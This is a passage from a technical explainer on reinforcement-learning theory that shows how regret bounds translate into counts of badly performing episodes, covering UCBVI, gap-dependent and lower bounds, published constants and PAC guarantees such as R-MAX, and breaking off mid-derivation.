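# Turning reinforcement-learning regret bounds into counts of bad episodes

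## What are regret, a bad episode and a high-probability guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions, receiving rewards and adjusting. The agent has to do badly some of the time, because it can only find out what an untried action leads to by taking it. Theorists usually limit the damage by bounding regret, the total reward that the agent forgoes over a run compared with an agent that knew the best behaviour from the start. Regret is a sum, but someone responsible for a learner in a clinic usually wants a count of how many episodes will go badly, and wants to know how badly.

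### Episodes, policies and gaps

The standard setting is the episodic Markov decision process, which has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and collects a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a new state at random. The probabilities of that move depend only on the current state, the action and the step number, which is what makes the process "Markov". Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, use a small test case called RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can swim against the current or turn back. It has $S=5$, $A=2$ and $H=10$.

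After step $H$, the environment resets the agent to the starting state, or to a new one drawn from a fixed distribution. Only the agent's data carry over. The agent knows $S$, $A$ and $H$ but not the transition probabilities. Most papers assume it also knows the rewards. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simplification makes little difference.

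A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state and each step. The step matters because early in an episode it can pay to travel towards a rewarding region, while near the end only immediate reward is worth having. The expected return of a policy is the average total reward it would earn in an episode,

$$\rho^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h,h)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],$$

and $\rho^\star$ is the highest expected return that any policy achieves. If the agent plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its gap in that episode is

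$$\Delta_k = \rho^\star - \rho^{\pi_k}, \qquad 0 \le \Delta_k \le H.$$

This notation comes from Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, and so do the two quantities built on the gap. Regret after $T$ episodes is the sum of the gaps so far. The number of bad episodes at level $\varepsilon$ counts the gaps above $\varepsilon$ over a run that never ends:

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_k, \qquad N_\varepsilon = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{1}\{\Delta_k > \varepsilon\}.$$

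(Many papers write $K$ for the number of episodes and keep $T$ for the number of steps, which is $H$ times larger. Drago and colleagues do, so their formulas need translating.)

The gap is a property of the policy, not of what happened when the agent played it. An optimal policy has a gap of zero even if bad luck gives it a low return in an episode. The agent cannot calculate the gap from its own experience because it does not know $\rho^\star$. Experimenters can calculate it only because they built the environment.

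Some authors, including Belomestny and colleagues, define regret with the rewards the agent actually collected. The two definitions differ by the accumulated noise of $T$ episodes, which is not always small. A standard inequality for sums of zero-mean noise limits this difference to $H\sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality in the form needed here. For a million ten-step episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 27,000 in either direction, so a learner with a true regret of 1,000 could easily appear to do better than the optimal policy.

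The running example has $S=10$ states, $A=5$ actions, $H=10$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and $\delta = 0.05$. Each gap is therefore at most 10, and the regret is at most $10T$.

### Area against level

Plot the gap of each episode as a bar of width one. $R(T)$ is the area of the bars up to episode $T$, and $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of bars that stick out above a horizontal line at height $\varepsilon$. Very different pictures can have the same area. Each of these three runs has a regret of exactly 1,000 after a million episodes:

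| Gaps in the first million episodes | Regret | Gaps above 5 | Gaps above 0.5 | Gaps above 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes with gap 10, the rest 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 episodes with gap 1, the rest 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| every episode with gap 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the first run, the agent has a hundred episodes as bad as the setting permits. In each one, the best policy would have earned the full 10 on average, and the agent's policy earned nothing. In the last run, no single episode is bad enough to complain about. Regret also doesn't depend on the order of the episodes, so $R(10^6)$ would be the same if the hundred terrible episodes were the first hundred, the last hundred, or one in every ten thousand.

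There is an exact relation between area and level. Write $N_\varepsilon(T)$ for the number of bad episodes among the first $T$. Cutting the area into thin horizontal strips instead of vertical bars gives

$$R(T) = \int_0^H N_\varepsilon(T)\,d\varepsilon.$$

For the three runs the integral is $100\times 10$, $1{,}000 \times 1$ and $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001$, each equal to $1{,}000$. The counts at all levels therefore determine the regret, which is the area under the profile of counts. The regret alone gives only this area, so it can't identify which of the three runs took place. It still limits the count at each level, because the count at every lower level must be at least as high.

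### Where the bad episodes of an optimistic learner come from

An agent that explores purely at random can almost never find a reward in some problems. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a combination lock: each step has one correct action, any wrong action leads to a dead state, and the only reward comes at the end. With five actions and ten steps, a random agent opens the lock about once in $5^{10}$ (9.8 million) episodes.

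Most algorithms with good regret bounds explore by optimism instead. The best-known is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In the simple version that Jamieson presents, the algorithm begins each episode with its visit counts: how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, call this $n$, and which states followed. The observed frequencies are its estimate $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities. Around each estimate it puts a confidence width, a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulate:

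$$b(s,a,h) = H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2THSA/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It then plans backwards from the last step, adding the width to the reward as a bonus:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; r(s,a,h) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a,h)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a,h)\Big\},$$

with $\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$ and $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$. For one episode it plays whichever action has the highest $\hat Q$, and afterwards it updates the counts. The effect is to play the policy that would be best if the environment were about as favourable as the data still allow.

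In the running example with a million episodes planned, the width is about $34/\sqrt{n}$. An action needs twelve visits before its bonus drops below 10, the most any policy can earn in an episode, and after 10,000 visits the bonus is still 0.34. The agent therefore acts on very optimistic estimates until it has plenty of data.

That generosity makes the analysis work. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every confidence width is wide enough at once, and in that case the optimistic value $\hat\rho_k$ of the policy chosen in episode $k$ is at least $\rho^\star$. The proof goes backwards through the episode. After the last step both values are zero. If the estimates for the next step are high enough, then the error in $\hat P$ can lower the estimate for this step by at most $b$, which the bonus has already added back. Replacing $\rho^\star$ by something at least as large gives

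$$\Delta_k = \rho^\star - \rho^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \hat\rho_k - \rho^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(s_h,a_h,h) + (\hat P - P)\hat V_{h+1}(s_h,a_h,h)\,\big],$$

where $P$ is the true transition law, $(\hat P - P)\hat V_{h+1}$ is the error that the estimated transitions cause in the value of the next state, and the expectation runs over an episode of $\pi_k$ in the real environment.

So when such a learner has a bad episode, its model has overestimated the reward of the policy it played. If the gap is 2, the model's estimate was at least 2 units higher than what the policy earns on average. The excess arose at states the policy actually visits, and averaged at least 0.2 per step. An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad episode, because early on the model overestimates nearly every policy, and the agent may happen to play an excellent one.

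The location of the errors matters as much as their sign. A policy with a large gap leads the agent to places where the widths are still large, and the data it collects there shrinks them. Since the $j$-th visit to a given state, action and step contributes a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{j}$, and $\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\sqrt{j} \le 2\sqrt{n}$, the total over $T$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which is why most regret bounds contain a square root.

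Two qualifications apply. The inequality needs the widths to hold, and Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, note that optimism can fail in the rare runs where the estimated model strays too far from the true one. And not every good algorithm is strictly optimistic. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, shrink the bonuses so far that the estimated value can fall below $\rho^\star$. For their algorithm

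$$\Delta_k = (\rho^\star - \hat\rho_k) + (\hat\rho_k - \rho^{\pi_k}),$$

and the first bracket can be positive, so an episode can also go badly because the model underrated the best policy. What they gain is an expected regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ for large $T$, which matches the known lower limit for the worst environment up to that constant.

In the running example, $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ is about 224,000 after a million episodes, an average gap of 0.22 per episode. The three runs with regret 1,000 are far better than anything a worst-case theorem guarantees at this size. Proved bounds with explicit constants are even weaker. Jamieson's basic bound for UCBVI, $H^2S\sqrt{8AT\log(2THSA/\delta)}$, is about 31 million, although regret after a million episodes cannot exceed 10 million. The maximum possible regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bound falls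 below it only after about 11 million episodes.

Regret in actual runs can be lower than the bounds, but the constants still matter. On random problems with three states and three actions, Drago and colleagues found that the regret of UCBVI with a simple bonus like the one above began to grow more slowly than $T$ only in runs of a million episodes. Versions with a bonus that adapts to the estimated variance did much better.

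### Three ways for a regret bound to hold

Regret is random because an algorithm run twice in the same environment can encounter different transitions, learn different things and end with different total regret. A bound $F(T)$ on regret can therefore hold in several senses, which Dann and colleagues distinguish.

An expected-regret bound, $\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le F(T)$, limits the average regret over runs, but a single run's regret can be much larger than $F(T)$. For example, the expected regret after a million episodes is 1,000 if one run in 10,000 has the maximum regret of 10 million and all the others have none.

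A high-probability bound at one $T$ limits the share of runs that go over:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(T) > F(T,\delta)\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one run in twenty, on average, has a regret above $F$, and the bound does not limit how far above. Converting this to a bound on expected regret requires assuming the worst about the failed runs, which adds $\delta HT$, as Zamir and colleagues explain. In the running example, this adds 500,000 at $\delta = 0.05$, so theorists who want an expected bound choose $\delta$ near $1/T$, which makes the logarithm inside $F$ slightly larger. Khodadadian and Moharrami make the related complaint that such a bound describes the distribution of regret at a single point, for a $\delta$ that the user had to pick in advance.

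The fixed $T$ is also a restriction. The confidence width above contains $T$, so the user must choose the length of the run before it starts. Gaps are never negative, so regret never falls, and a bound of $F(10^6)$ on the regret after a million episodes also holds at every earlier time. But regret over the first thousand episodes can't exceed 10,000 anyway, so the bound is no help there if $F(10^6)$ is larger than that. It also implies nothing about episodes after the millionth.

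A uniform high-probability bound covers all $T$ at once:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{there is a } T \text{ with } R(T) > F(T,\delta)\big) \le \delta.$$

This is stronger than having the single-$T$ bound separately for each $T$, because different runs may fail at different times. With ten checkpoints that each have a 5% failure probability, up to half of all runs could fail at one or more of them. Dividing the 5% among the checkpoints, 0.5% to each, fixes this. For infinitely many $T$, each one gets a share proportional to $1/T^2$, so that the shares add up to $\delta$. Because $F$ usually depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$, this adds little more than an extra $\log T$ inside the bound, provided that the algorithm can run without knowing $T$. Khodadadian and Moharrami analyse both bonuses set from the total number of episodes and bonuses that use only the index of the current episode.

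## How many bad episodes does a square-root regret bound allow?

Each bad episode at level $\varepsilon$ adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the regret, and no episode ever subtracts from it. If $N_\varepsilon(T)$ of the first $T$ episodes are bad, the regret is at least $\varepsilon N_\varepsilon(T)$, which rearranges to

$$N_\varepsilon(T) \le \frac{R(T)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This conversion is Markov's inequality. The argument involves no probability, so the bound on bad episodes has the same kind of guarantee as the regret bound. If $R(T) \le F(T)$ in 95% of runs, then in those same runs the number of bad episodes is at most $F(T)/\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once. A bound on expected regret limits the expected number in the same way. The inequality also covers gaps of exactly $\varepsilon$, which matters when $\varepsilon = H$ because no gap can exceed $H$.

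### A smaller share of a larger number

For a regret bound of the form $c\sqrt{T}$, the conversion gives

$$N_\varepsilon(T) \le \frac{c\sqrt{T}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{N_\varepsilon(T)}{T} \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon\sqrt{T}}.$$

As $T$ grows, the limit on the number of bad episodes rises as $\sqrt{T}$, so the limit on their share falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Take $H=10$ and $c=100$, which is about as good a $c$ as one could hope for. In the running example, the best worst-case rates, without their constants and logarithms, correspond to $c=71$ if the transition law is the same at every step and $c=224$ if it changes from step to step.

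| Permitted episodes, with their share | $T=10^4$ | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap of 10 (worst possible) | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (0.1%) |
| gap of 1 or more | all | 100,000 (10%) | 1,000,000 (1%) |
| gap of 0.1 or more | all | all | 10,000,000 (10%) |

The bound allows up to 10,000 episodes of the worst possible kind after a million episodes, and up to 100,000 after a hundred million. The bound on average regret per episode falls tenfold over that span, but anyone responsible for each episode may have to answer for up to 90,000 more of the worst kind.

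A run can't reach all the limits in one column at once, because they all come from the same bound on total regret. With $T=10^6$, 10,000 episodes with the worst possible gap add up to the entire permitted regret of 100,000, so every other episode must have a gap of zero. A run that reached the limit at every gap level would have a regret of $F\,(1+\ln(HT/F))$, where $F$ is the bound, which here is 5.6 times the permitted regret.

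The formula can also be turned round. To push the share of bad episodes below a target $p$, the run must last

$$T \ge \left(\frac{c}{p\,\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

episodes. At level 1 this takes $10^8$ episodes for a share of 1% and $10^{10}$ for a share of 0.1%. By then the permitted number is $c^2/(p\varepsilon^2)$, which is a million in one case and ten million in the other. Cutting the share tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many episodes and lets in ten times as many bad ones.

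Running longer doesn't do the same for the number of bad episodes, because the limit on that number keeps rising. With this bound, the only way to guarantee fewer bad episodes is to stop earlier. For example, the bound guarantees at most 100 worst-possible episodes only for runs of up to 100 episodes, which couldn't contain more than 100 anyway.

### Why no better count follows from regret alone

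For a single fixed $T$, no argument can get a smaller count out of the same regret bound. A learner that plays a policy of gap $\varepsilon$ in $F(T)/\varepsilon$ episodes and an optimal policy in the rest has regret exactly $F(T)$, which the bound allows, and it has $F(T)/\varepsilon$ bad episodes.

A bound that holds at every $T$ looks more restrictive, since the learner can't spend its whole budget early. But suppose a learner plays a policy of gap 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal policy otherwise. The first $T$ episodes contain $\lfloor\sqrt{T}\rfloor$ square numbers, so

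$$R(T) = \lfloor\sqrt{T}\rfloor \le \sqrt{T} \quad\text{for every } T.$$

This is much better than any theorem guarantees for a realistic problem, but the learner never stops having bad episodes. They become rarer, but each is exactly as bad as the one in episode 1. After the bad episode at 1,000,000, for example, the next comes 2,001 episodes later.

The square-numbered learner is a special case of a result by Dann and colleagues, part (c) of their Theorem 2. They take any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, and build a learner that satisfies it and still has infinitely many bad episodes. The construction needs an environment with a policy of some gap $\varepsilon > 0$ and a function $L(T)$ that never falls, stays below the bound and tends to infinity. The learner plays the bad policy in episode $k$ whenever

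$$\lfloor L(k-1)/\varepsilon \rfloor \ne \lfloor L(k)/\varepsilon \rfloor,$$

that is, whenever the budget has grown enough to pay for one more. With $L(k)=\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon=1$ this gives the square numbers. With $L(k)=\ln k$ the bad episodes are 3, 8, 21, 55, 149 and so on, 13 of them in the first million episodes and 18 in the first hundred million. That is a tiny number, but it still has no limit. Only a regret bound that stops growing altogether puts a finite limit on bad episodes over an unlimited run.

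Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could therefore still give infinitely many patients the worst possible drug treatment.

The proof uses an unrealistic learner that has the optimal policy built in and deviates from it on a fixed schedule. The theorem therefore limits what one can infer from a regret bound, but does not establish whether a sensible algorithm behaves this way.

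### Why real algorithms keep retrying bad actions

Many of them do, and the simplest case, with one state, one step and two actions, shows why. Jamieson gives the optimistic algorithm a confidence width of $\sqrt{\log(2AT/\delta)/(2n)}$ after $n$ tries of an action. Replacing $T$ with the current episode number $k$ lets the algorithm run forever. With $\delta=0.05$, the width is then $\sqrt{\log(80k)/(2n)}$.

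Suppose one action earns 0.5 less than the other on average. After a long run, the agent knows the value of the better action almost exactly, so it tries the worse one whenever that action's width exceeds 0.5, which happens when $n < 2\log(80k)$. This gives about 36 tries in the first million episodes and 46 in the first hundred million. While the agent avoids the worse action, $n$ stays the same and $\log(80k)$ grows slowly, until the optimistic estimate of the worse action again exceeds the value of the better one. The agent then tries the worse action, its width shrinks slightly, and the cycle repeats.

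Dann and colleagues find the same flaw in UCBVI and in UCRL2, an older optimistic algorithm. Both use widths proportional to $\sqrt{\log T/n}$. If $T$ is the number of episodes so far, these widths can grow, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

UCBVI as published in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* differs slightly because it takes $T$ as an input and never lets an estimate rise above its previous value. Within one run of planned length, the agent may therefore permanently abandon an action. But the guarantee ends at $T$, so a user who wants to continue has to restart the algorithm repeatedly with a larger $T$. Each restart widens the margins and sends the agent back to actions it had abandoned.

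How bad an episode becomes when the agent retries an action depends on where the action is. Define the action gap $g_h(s,a)$ as the reward an agent loses on average if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acts optimally from then on. (Most papers write $\Delta_h(s,a)$, which is easy to confuse with the gap $\Delta_k$ of an episode.) The two kinds of gap are linked by an exact identity, which Jamieson derives:

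$$\Delta_k = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} w_h(s,a)\,g_h(s,a),$$

where $w_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy of episode $k$ reaches $s$ at step $h$ and takes $a$ there. Retrying an action with an action gap of 5 in the starting state therefore gives an episode gap of at least 5. If the policy reaches the state only once in a hundred episodes, the same mistake contributes 0.05.

An agent has good reason to retry actions. If it gives one up for good, it takes a small risk of losing the best action and, with it, a fixed amount in every later episode, which would make its expected regret grow linearly. The agent also retries the worst actions least often, because the number of tries is proportional to $\log k$ divided by the square of the action gap. Retrying is still a defect, but in this example the number of bad episodes it causes grows logarithmically, far more slowly than a $\sqrt{T}$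 bound permits. Widths without the $\log T$ can remove this defect.

### Where the square root comes from

No algorithm can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in every environment. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that for every algorithm there is an environment in which expected regret after $T$ episodes is at least a constant times $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$. If the transition law is the same at every step, the lower bound is a constant times $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$.

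The hard environment works like a bank of slot machines. The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then walks down a tree of states to a leaf and takes an action there, which leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode or to a bad state that gives none. Both outcomes are equally likely, except that one action, at one leaf and one particular step, has a slightly better chance of reaching the good state. The agent has roughly $HSA$ combinations of step, leaf and action to choose from.

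A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Spread over $HSA$ combinations, $T$ episodes allow about $T/(HSA)$ tries of each. The observed frequency of success then has an error of about $\sqrt{HSA/T}$, and an advantage smaller than this stays hidden. Missing it costs about $H$ times the advantage in nearly every episode, so

$$R(T) \approx T \cdot H\sqrt{\frac{HSA}{T}} = \sqrt{H^3SAT}.$$

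For a million episodes of the running example, the hidden advantage is about 2 percentage points and the gap is about 0.22. So the regret that no algorithm can avoid consists of a very large number of mild episodes, and there may be no bad episodes at level 1.

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to see because it gives a more recent lower bound with explicit constants. Its environment has three states, and only the first action of each episode matters. One of the $A$ actions, chosen at random and unknown to the agent, is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The bound applies to the average regret over the worst cases, where a case includes both the random choice of environment and the randomness of the run. For five actions, ten steps per episode, a million episodes and the worst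 5% of cases, the formula gives a regret of at least 5,200 for any algorithm. This uses an advantage of about 0.0012 in the better action's probability of leading to the good state, so an episode that starts with a wrong action has a gap of about 0.01. A regret of 5,200 therefore corresponds to about half a million such episodes, and no policy in this environment has a larger gap.

The $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound on regret therefore doesn't imply a lower bound on the number of severe episodes. The conversion at the start of this section shows that small regret means few severe episodes, but regret can be large without any severe episodes.

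### Environments with clear differences between actions

The hard environments depend on $T$, because in a longer run the better action's advantage must be smaller to go undetected. In any single environment the action gaps are fixed, so an agent that runs for long enough can tell the actions apart. The usual measure of difficulty is the smallest action gap above zero, $g_{\min}$, as *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines it. In a finite environment $g_{\min}$ is always positive, unless every action is optimal everywhere, so the difficulty depends on how small it is.

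Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, prove that optimistic algorithms then have regret that grows only as $\log T$, and that the bound holds for any number of episodes. (Some older algorithms need slightly modified widths, and without them the growth is $\log^2 T$.) The main step is a counting argument. An optimistic agent takes a bad action either because the width of that action is still at least $g/(4H)$, where $g$ is the action gap, or because of errors later in the episode, which the proof counts at those later steps. Write $\ell$ for the logarithmic factor in the width, which is then about $H\sqrt{\ell/n}$. It falls below $g/(4H)$ after

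$$n = \frac{16H^4\ell}{g^2}$$

visits, and the widths over all those visits add up to at most $2H\sqrt{\ell n} = 8H^3\ell/g$. Since $\ell$ grows as $\log T$, the total does too. Optimal actions need separate treatment because their action gap is zero.

A regret of $C\log T$ allows at most $C\log T/\varepsilon$ bad episodes. As $T$ grows from a million to a hundred million episodes, this limit rises by a third, while the square-root limit rises tenfold.

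The constant $C$ can be very large, though. With $H=10$, an action gap of 0.5 and a million episodes, the counting argument gives a limit of about 17 million visits to a single bad action, more than the run contains. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper bound for an optimistic algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). Up to further logarithmic factors, the leading term is at most about $\log T$ times the sum of $H^2/g$ over all suboptimal combinations of state, action and step. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound.

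The running example has 400 such combinations if each state has one optimal action at each step. If all of them have an action gap of 0.5, the sum is 80,000, and $80{,}000\log T$ drops below $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ after about 40 million episodes. If the gaps are all 0.05, this takes 6.5 billion episodes. Both counts are too low because the full bound also contains a start-up term, $SAH^4\max(S,H)\log T$, which is about sixty times larger than the leading term when the gaps are 0.5.

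A single difficult state can also make the total regret much larger than the sum of $1/g$. Simchowitz and Jamieson construct an environment in which one state has a tiny action gap and all the others have action gaps of at least a half. The sum is at most about $S + 1/g_{\min}$, but the existing optimistic algorithms have a regret of at least about $S/g_{\min}$. They present this as a case of optimism causing too much exploration.

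*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) proves logarithmic regret for an algorithm that learns the values of actions directly, without building a model of the environment, and explores by adding randomness to those values. The algorithm doesn't need to know $g_{\min}$.

Simchowitz and Jamieson show that if an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than $T$ in every environment, then in some environments it must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this result to environments with too many states to list, where a limited number of features describes the rewards and transitions.

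That paper also notes that some high-probability bounds seem to be exceptions because they contain $\log(1/\delta)$ and no explicit $\log T$. If a regret bound really doesn't grow with $T$, dividing it by $\varepsilon$ gives a finite limit on bad episodes for an unlimited run. There is no contradiction, because expected regret also includes the runs in which the guarantee fails. The usual way to limit their contribution is to choose $\delta$ near $1/T$, which turns $\log(1/\delta)$ into $\log T$.

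### A published bound with its constants

All the numbers for $c=100$ assumed a bound without further terms. Published bounds are much less convenient. The best-known is the one for UCBVI-BF, the version of UCBVI whose bonus adapts to the estimated variance. It applies to environments whose transition law is the same at every step. Bongole and colleagues restate it with its constants, and with $T$ as the number of episodes it reads

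$$R(T) \le 30HL\sqrt{SAT} + 2500H^2S^2AL^2 + 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{TL}, \qquad L=\ln\frac{5H^2SAT}{\delta},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the running example ($S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$, $\delta=0.05$), the terms compare as follows with $HT$, the regret of a learner that does as badly as possible in every episode:

| Episodes | Terms with $\sqrt{T}$ | Middle term | Whole bound | $HT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
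| $10^6$ | 58 million | 91 billion | 91 billion | 10 million |
| $1.8\times10^{10}$ | 11 billion | 169 billion | 179 billion | 180 billion |
| $10^{12}$ | 87 billion | 208 billion | 295 billion | 10,000 billion |

The bound first falls below $HT$ after about 18 billion episodes. Until then, it allows every episode to be as bad as possible. After a trillion episodes, it still allows 29 billion of them, about 3%, to be that bad.

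The middle term causes the delay, since without it the bound would be informative after about 43 million episodes. It grows only with the square of a logarithm, so theorists call it "lower-order" and often leave it out when they quote the rate. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* requires at least $H^3S^3A$ steps for the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to dominate, which is five million steps, or half a million episodes, in the running example. But this condition ignores constants and logarithms. With them included, the $\sqrt{T}$ terms exceed the middle term only after about six trillion episodes.

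Drago and colleagues went through the proof again to reduce the constants. Their bound for UCBVI-BF is

$$R(T) \le 24e\,HL\sqrt{SAT} + 616e\,H^2S^2AL^2 + 4e\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{TL},$$

with $e\approx 2.72$. At first sight $24e\approx 65$ is worse than 30, but they believe that the original analysis left out a factor of $e$, so the fair comparison is between 24 and 30, and between 616 and 2,500. For the running example, the point at which the bound becomes informative moves from 54 billion episodes (the original with the missing factor put back) to 13 billion. That is a fourfold improvement, nearly all of it from the middle term, and still not a number of episodes that anyone will run in a clinic.

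The tighter proof improves the algorithm in practice because it allows smaller bonuses. The main part of the bonus shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the agent wastes fewer episodes on exploration. Measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87, compared with 1.25 for the leading term of the bound.

Measured regret was also far below the bound. In the small random test problems mentioned earlier, UCBVI-BF had clearly begun to learn within a million episodes. At a million episodes, with ten steps per episode and $\delta=0.05$, even the refined bound is nearly 300 times $HT$.

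A better bound doesn't guarantee a better algorithm either. MVP has the best known worst-case bound, which has no large start-up term and, up to logarithmic factors, the right rate for every run length. But its constants are large, and in the RiverSwim test its regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes when both versions of UCBVI-BF had levelled off noticeably. Dividing a published bound by $\varepsilon$ therefore predicts poorly how many bad episodes a learner will have. In a simulator, the experimenter can calculate the true gaps and count the bad episodes directly.

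## What does a PAC bound count, and what does it leave out?

A regret bound that keeps growing never gives a finite limit on bad episodes, so such a limit requires a guarantee that bounds their number directly. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this guarantee PAC, but they also use the name for a second guarantee, which places no limit on how badly the agent does while it learns.

### Two guarantees with one name

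PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The term comes from supervised learning, where a learner uses labelled examples to produce a rule for classifying new ones. The rule has to be only approximately correct (to within $\varepsilon$), and only probably so (with probability $1-\delta$).

PAC policy identification is the direct translation. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Fiechter in 1994. The agent plays as many episodes as it needs, stops after $\tau$ of them and outputs a policy $\hat\pi$ with

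$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho^\star - \rho^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The aim is to make $\tau$ small. BPI-UCRL, which Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse, shows how an agent can tell when to stop. It explores much like UCBVI, but it calculates a pessimistic value for each action as well as an optimistic one, by subtracting the confidence width instead of adding it. It stops once the best optimistic value and the best pessimistic value at the start of an episode differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and outputs the policy with the best pessimistic value. If the confidence bounds hold, $\rho^\star$ is at most the best optimistic value and the policy earns at least the best pessimistic value, so its gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

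This guarantee covers only $\hat\pi$. As Jamieson notes, it doesn't account for losses from exploration during training. A clinical trial that ends with the right recommendation would satisfy it, whatever happened to the participants. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, motivates the PAC framework with a trial that must not assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes, but then defines PAC as policy identification, which allows a trial to do so.

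The PAC mistake bound is what such a trial would need. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, defined the "sample complexity of exploration" as the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if this number stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem with probability $1-\delta$. They count steps because their environments never reset, a setting in which *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. For episodes, the condition reads

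$$\mathbb{P}\big(N_\varepsilon > F(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta.$$

Here every episode of an unlimited run counts, and the agent never has to announce that it has finished learning.

A simple change to the algorithm turns either guarantee into the other. If an identification algorithm keeps playing $\hat\pi$ after it stops exploring, then with probability $1-\delta$ only its first $\tau$ episodes can be bad. Conversely, if a learner with at most $N$ bad episodes plays $n$ episodes and outputs the policy from one of them at random, the chance of picking a bad one is at most $\delta + N/n$. The two guarantees therefore tend to have similar formulas and are easy to confuse, but one limits the length of training and the other limits the number of bad episodes.

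### How the bad episodes run out

The classic algorithm with a mistake bound is R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz. Early analyses needed an assumption about how quickly the agent's state stops depending on where it started. Kakade removed this assumption, according to the annotated bibliography *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, and Strehl and colleagues later simplified the argument. The argument is simpler still when learning is divided into episodes.

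The user fixes a number $m$ before the run. A "pair" is a state and an action at a given step, so the running example has $SAH = 500$ pairs. A pair becomes known once the agent has visited it $m$ times. R-MAX keeps a model of the environment in which known pairs behave as they did on their first $m$ visits, and every unknown pair leads to the maximum reward of 1 at each remaining step. In each episode, R-MAX plays the best policy for this model.

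Write $\hat\rho_k(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the model at episode $k$, and $p_k$ for the probability that the agent's policy $\pi_k$ reaches an unknown pair during the episode. Suppose $m$ is large enough that errors on known pairs change the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/4$. Then

$$\hat\rho_k(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \hat\rho_k(\pi^\star) \;\ge\; \rho^\star - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}, \qquad\quad \rho^{\pi_k} \;\ge\; \hat\rho_k(\pi_k) - \frac{\varepsilon}{4} - Hp_k.$$

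The first inequality holds because $\pi_k$ is the best policy in the model. The second holds because the model never underrates an unknown pair, so it can underrate the optimal policy only through errors on known pairs. The third says that the model can overrate $\pi_k$ in two ways: by $\varepsilon/4$ on known pairs, and by at most $H$ if the agent actually reaches an unknown pair. Together they give

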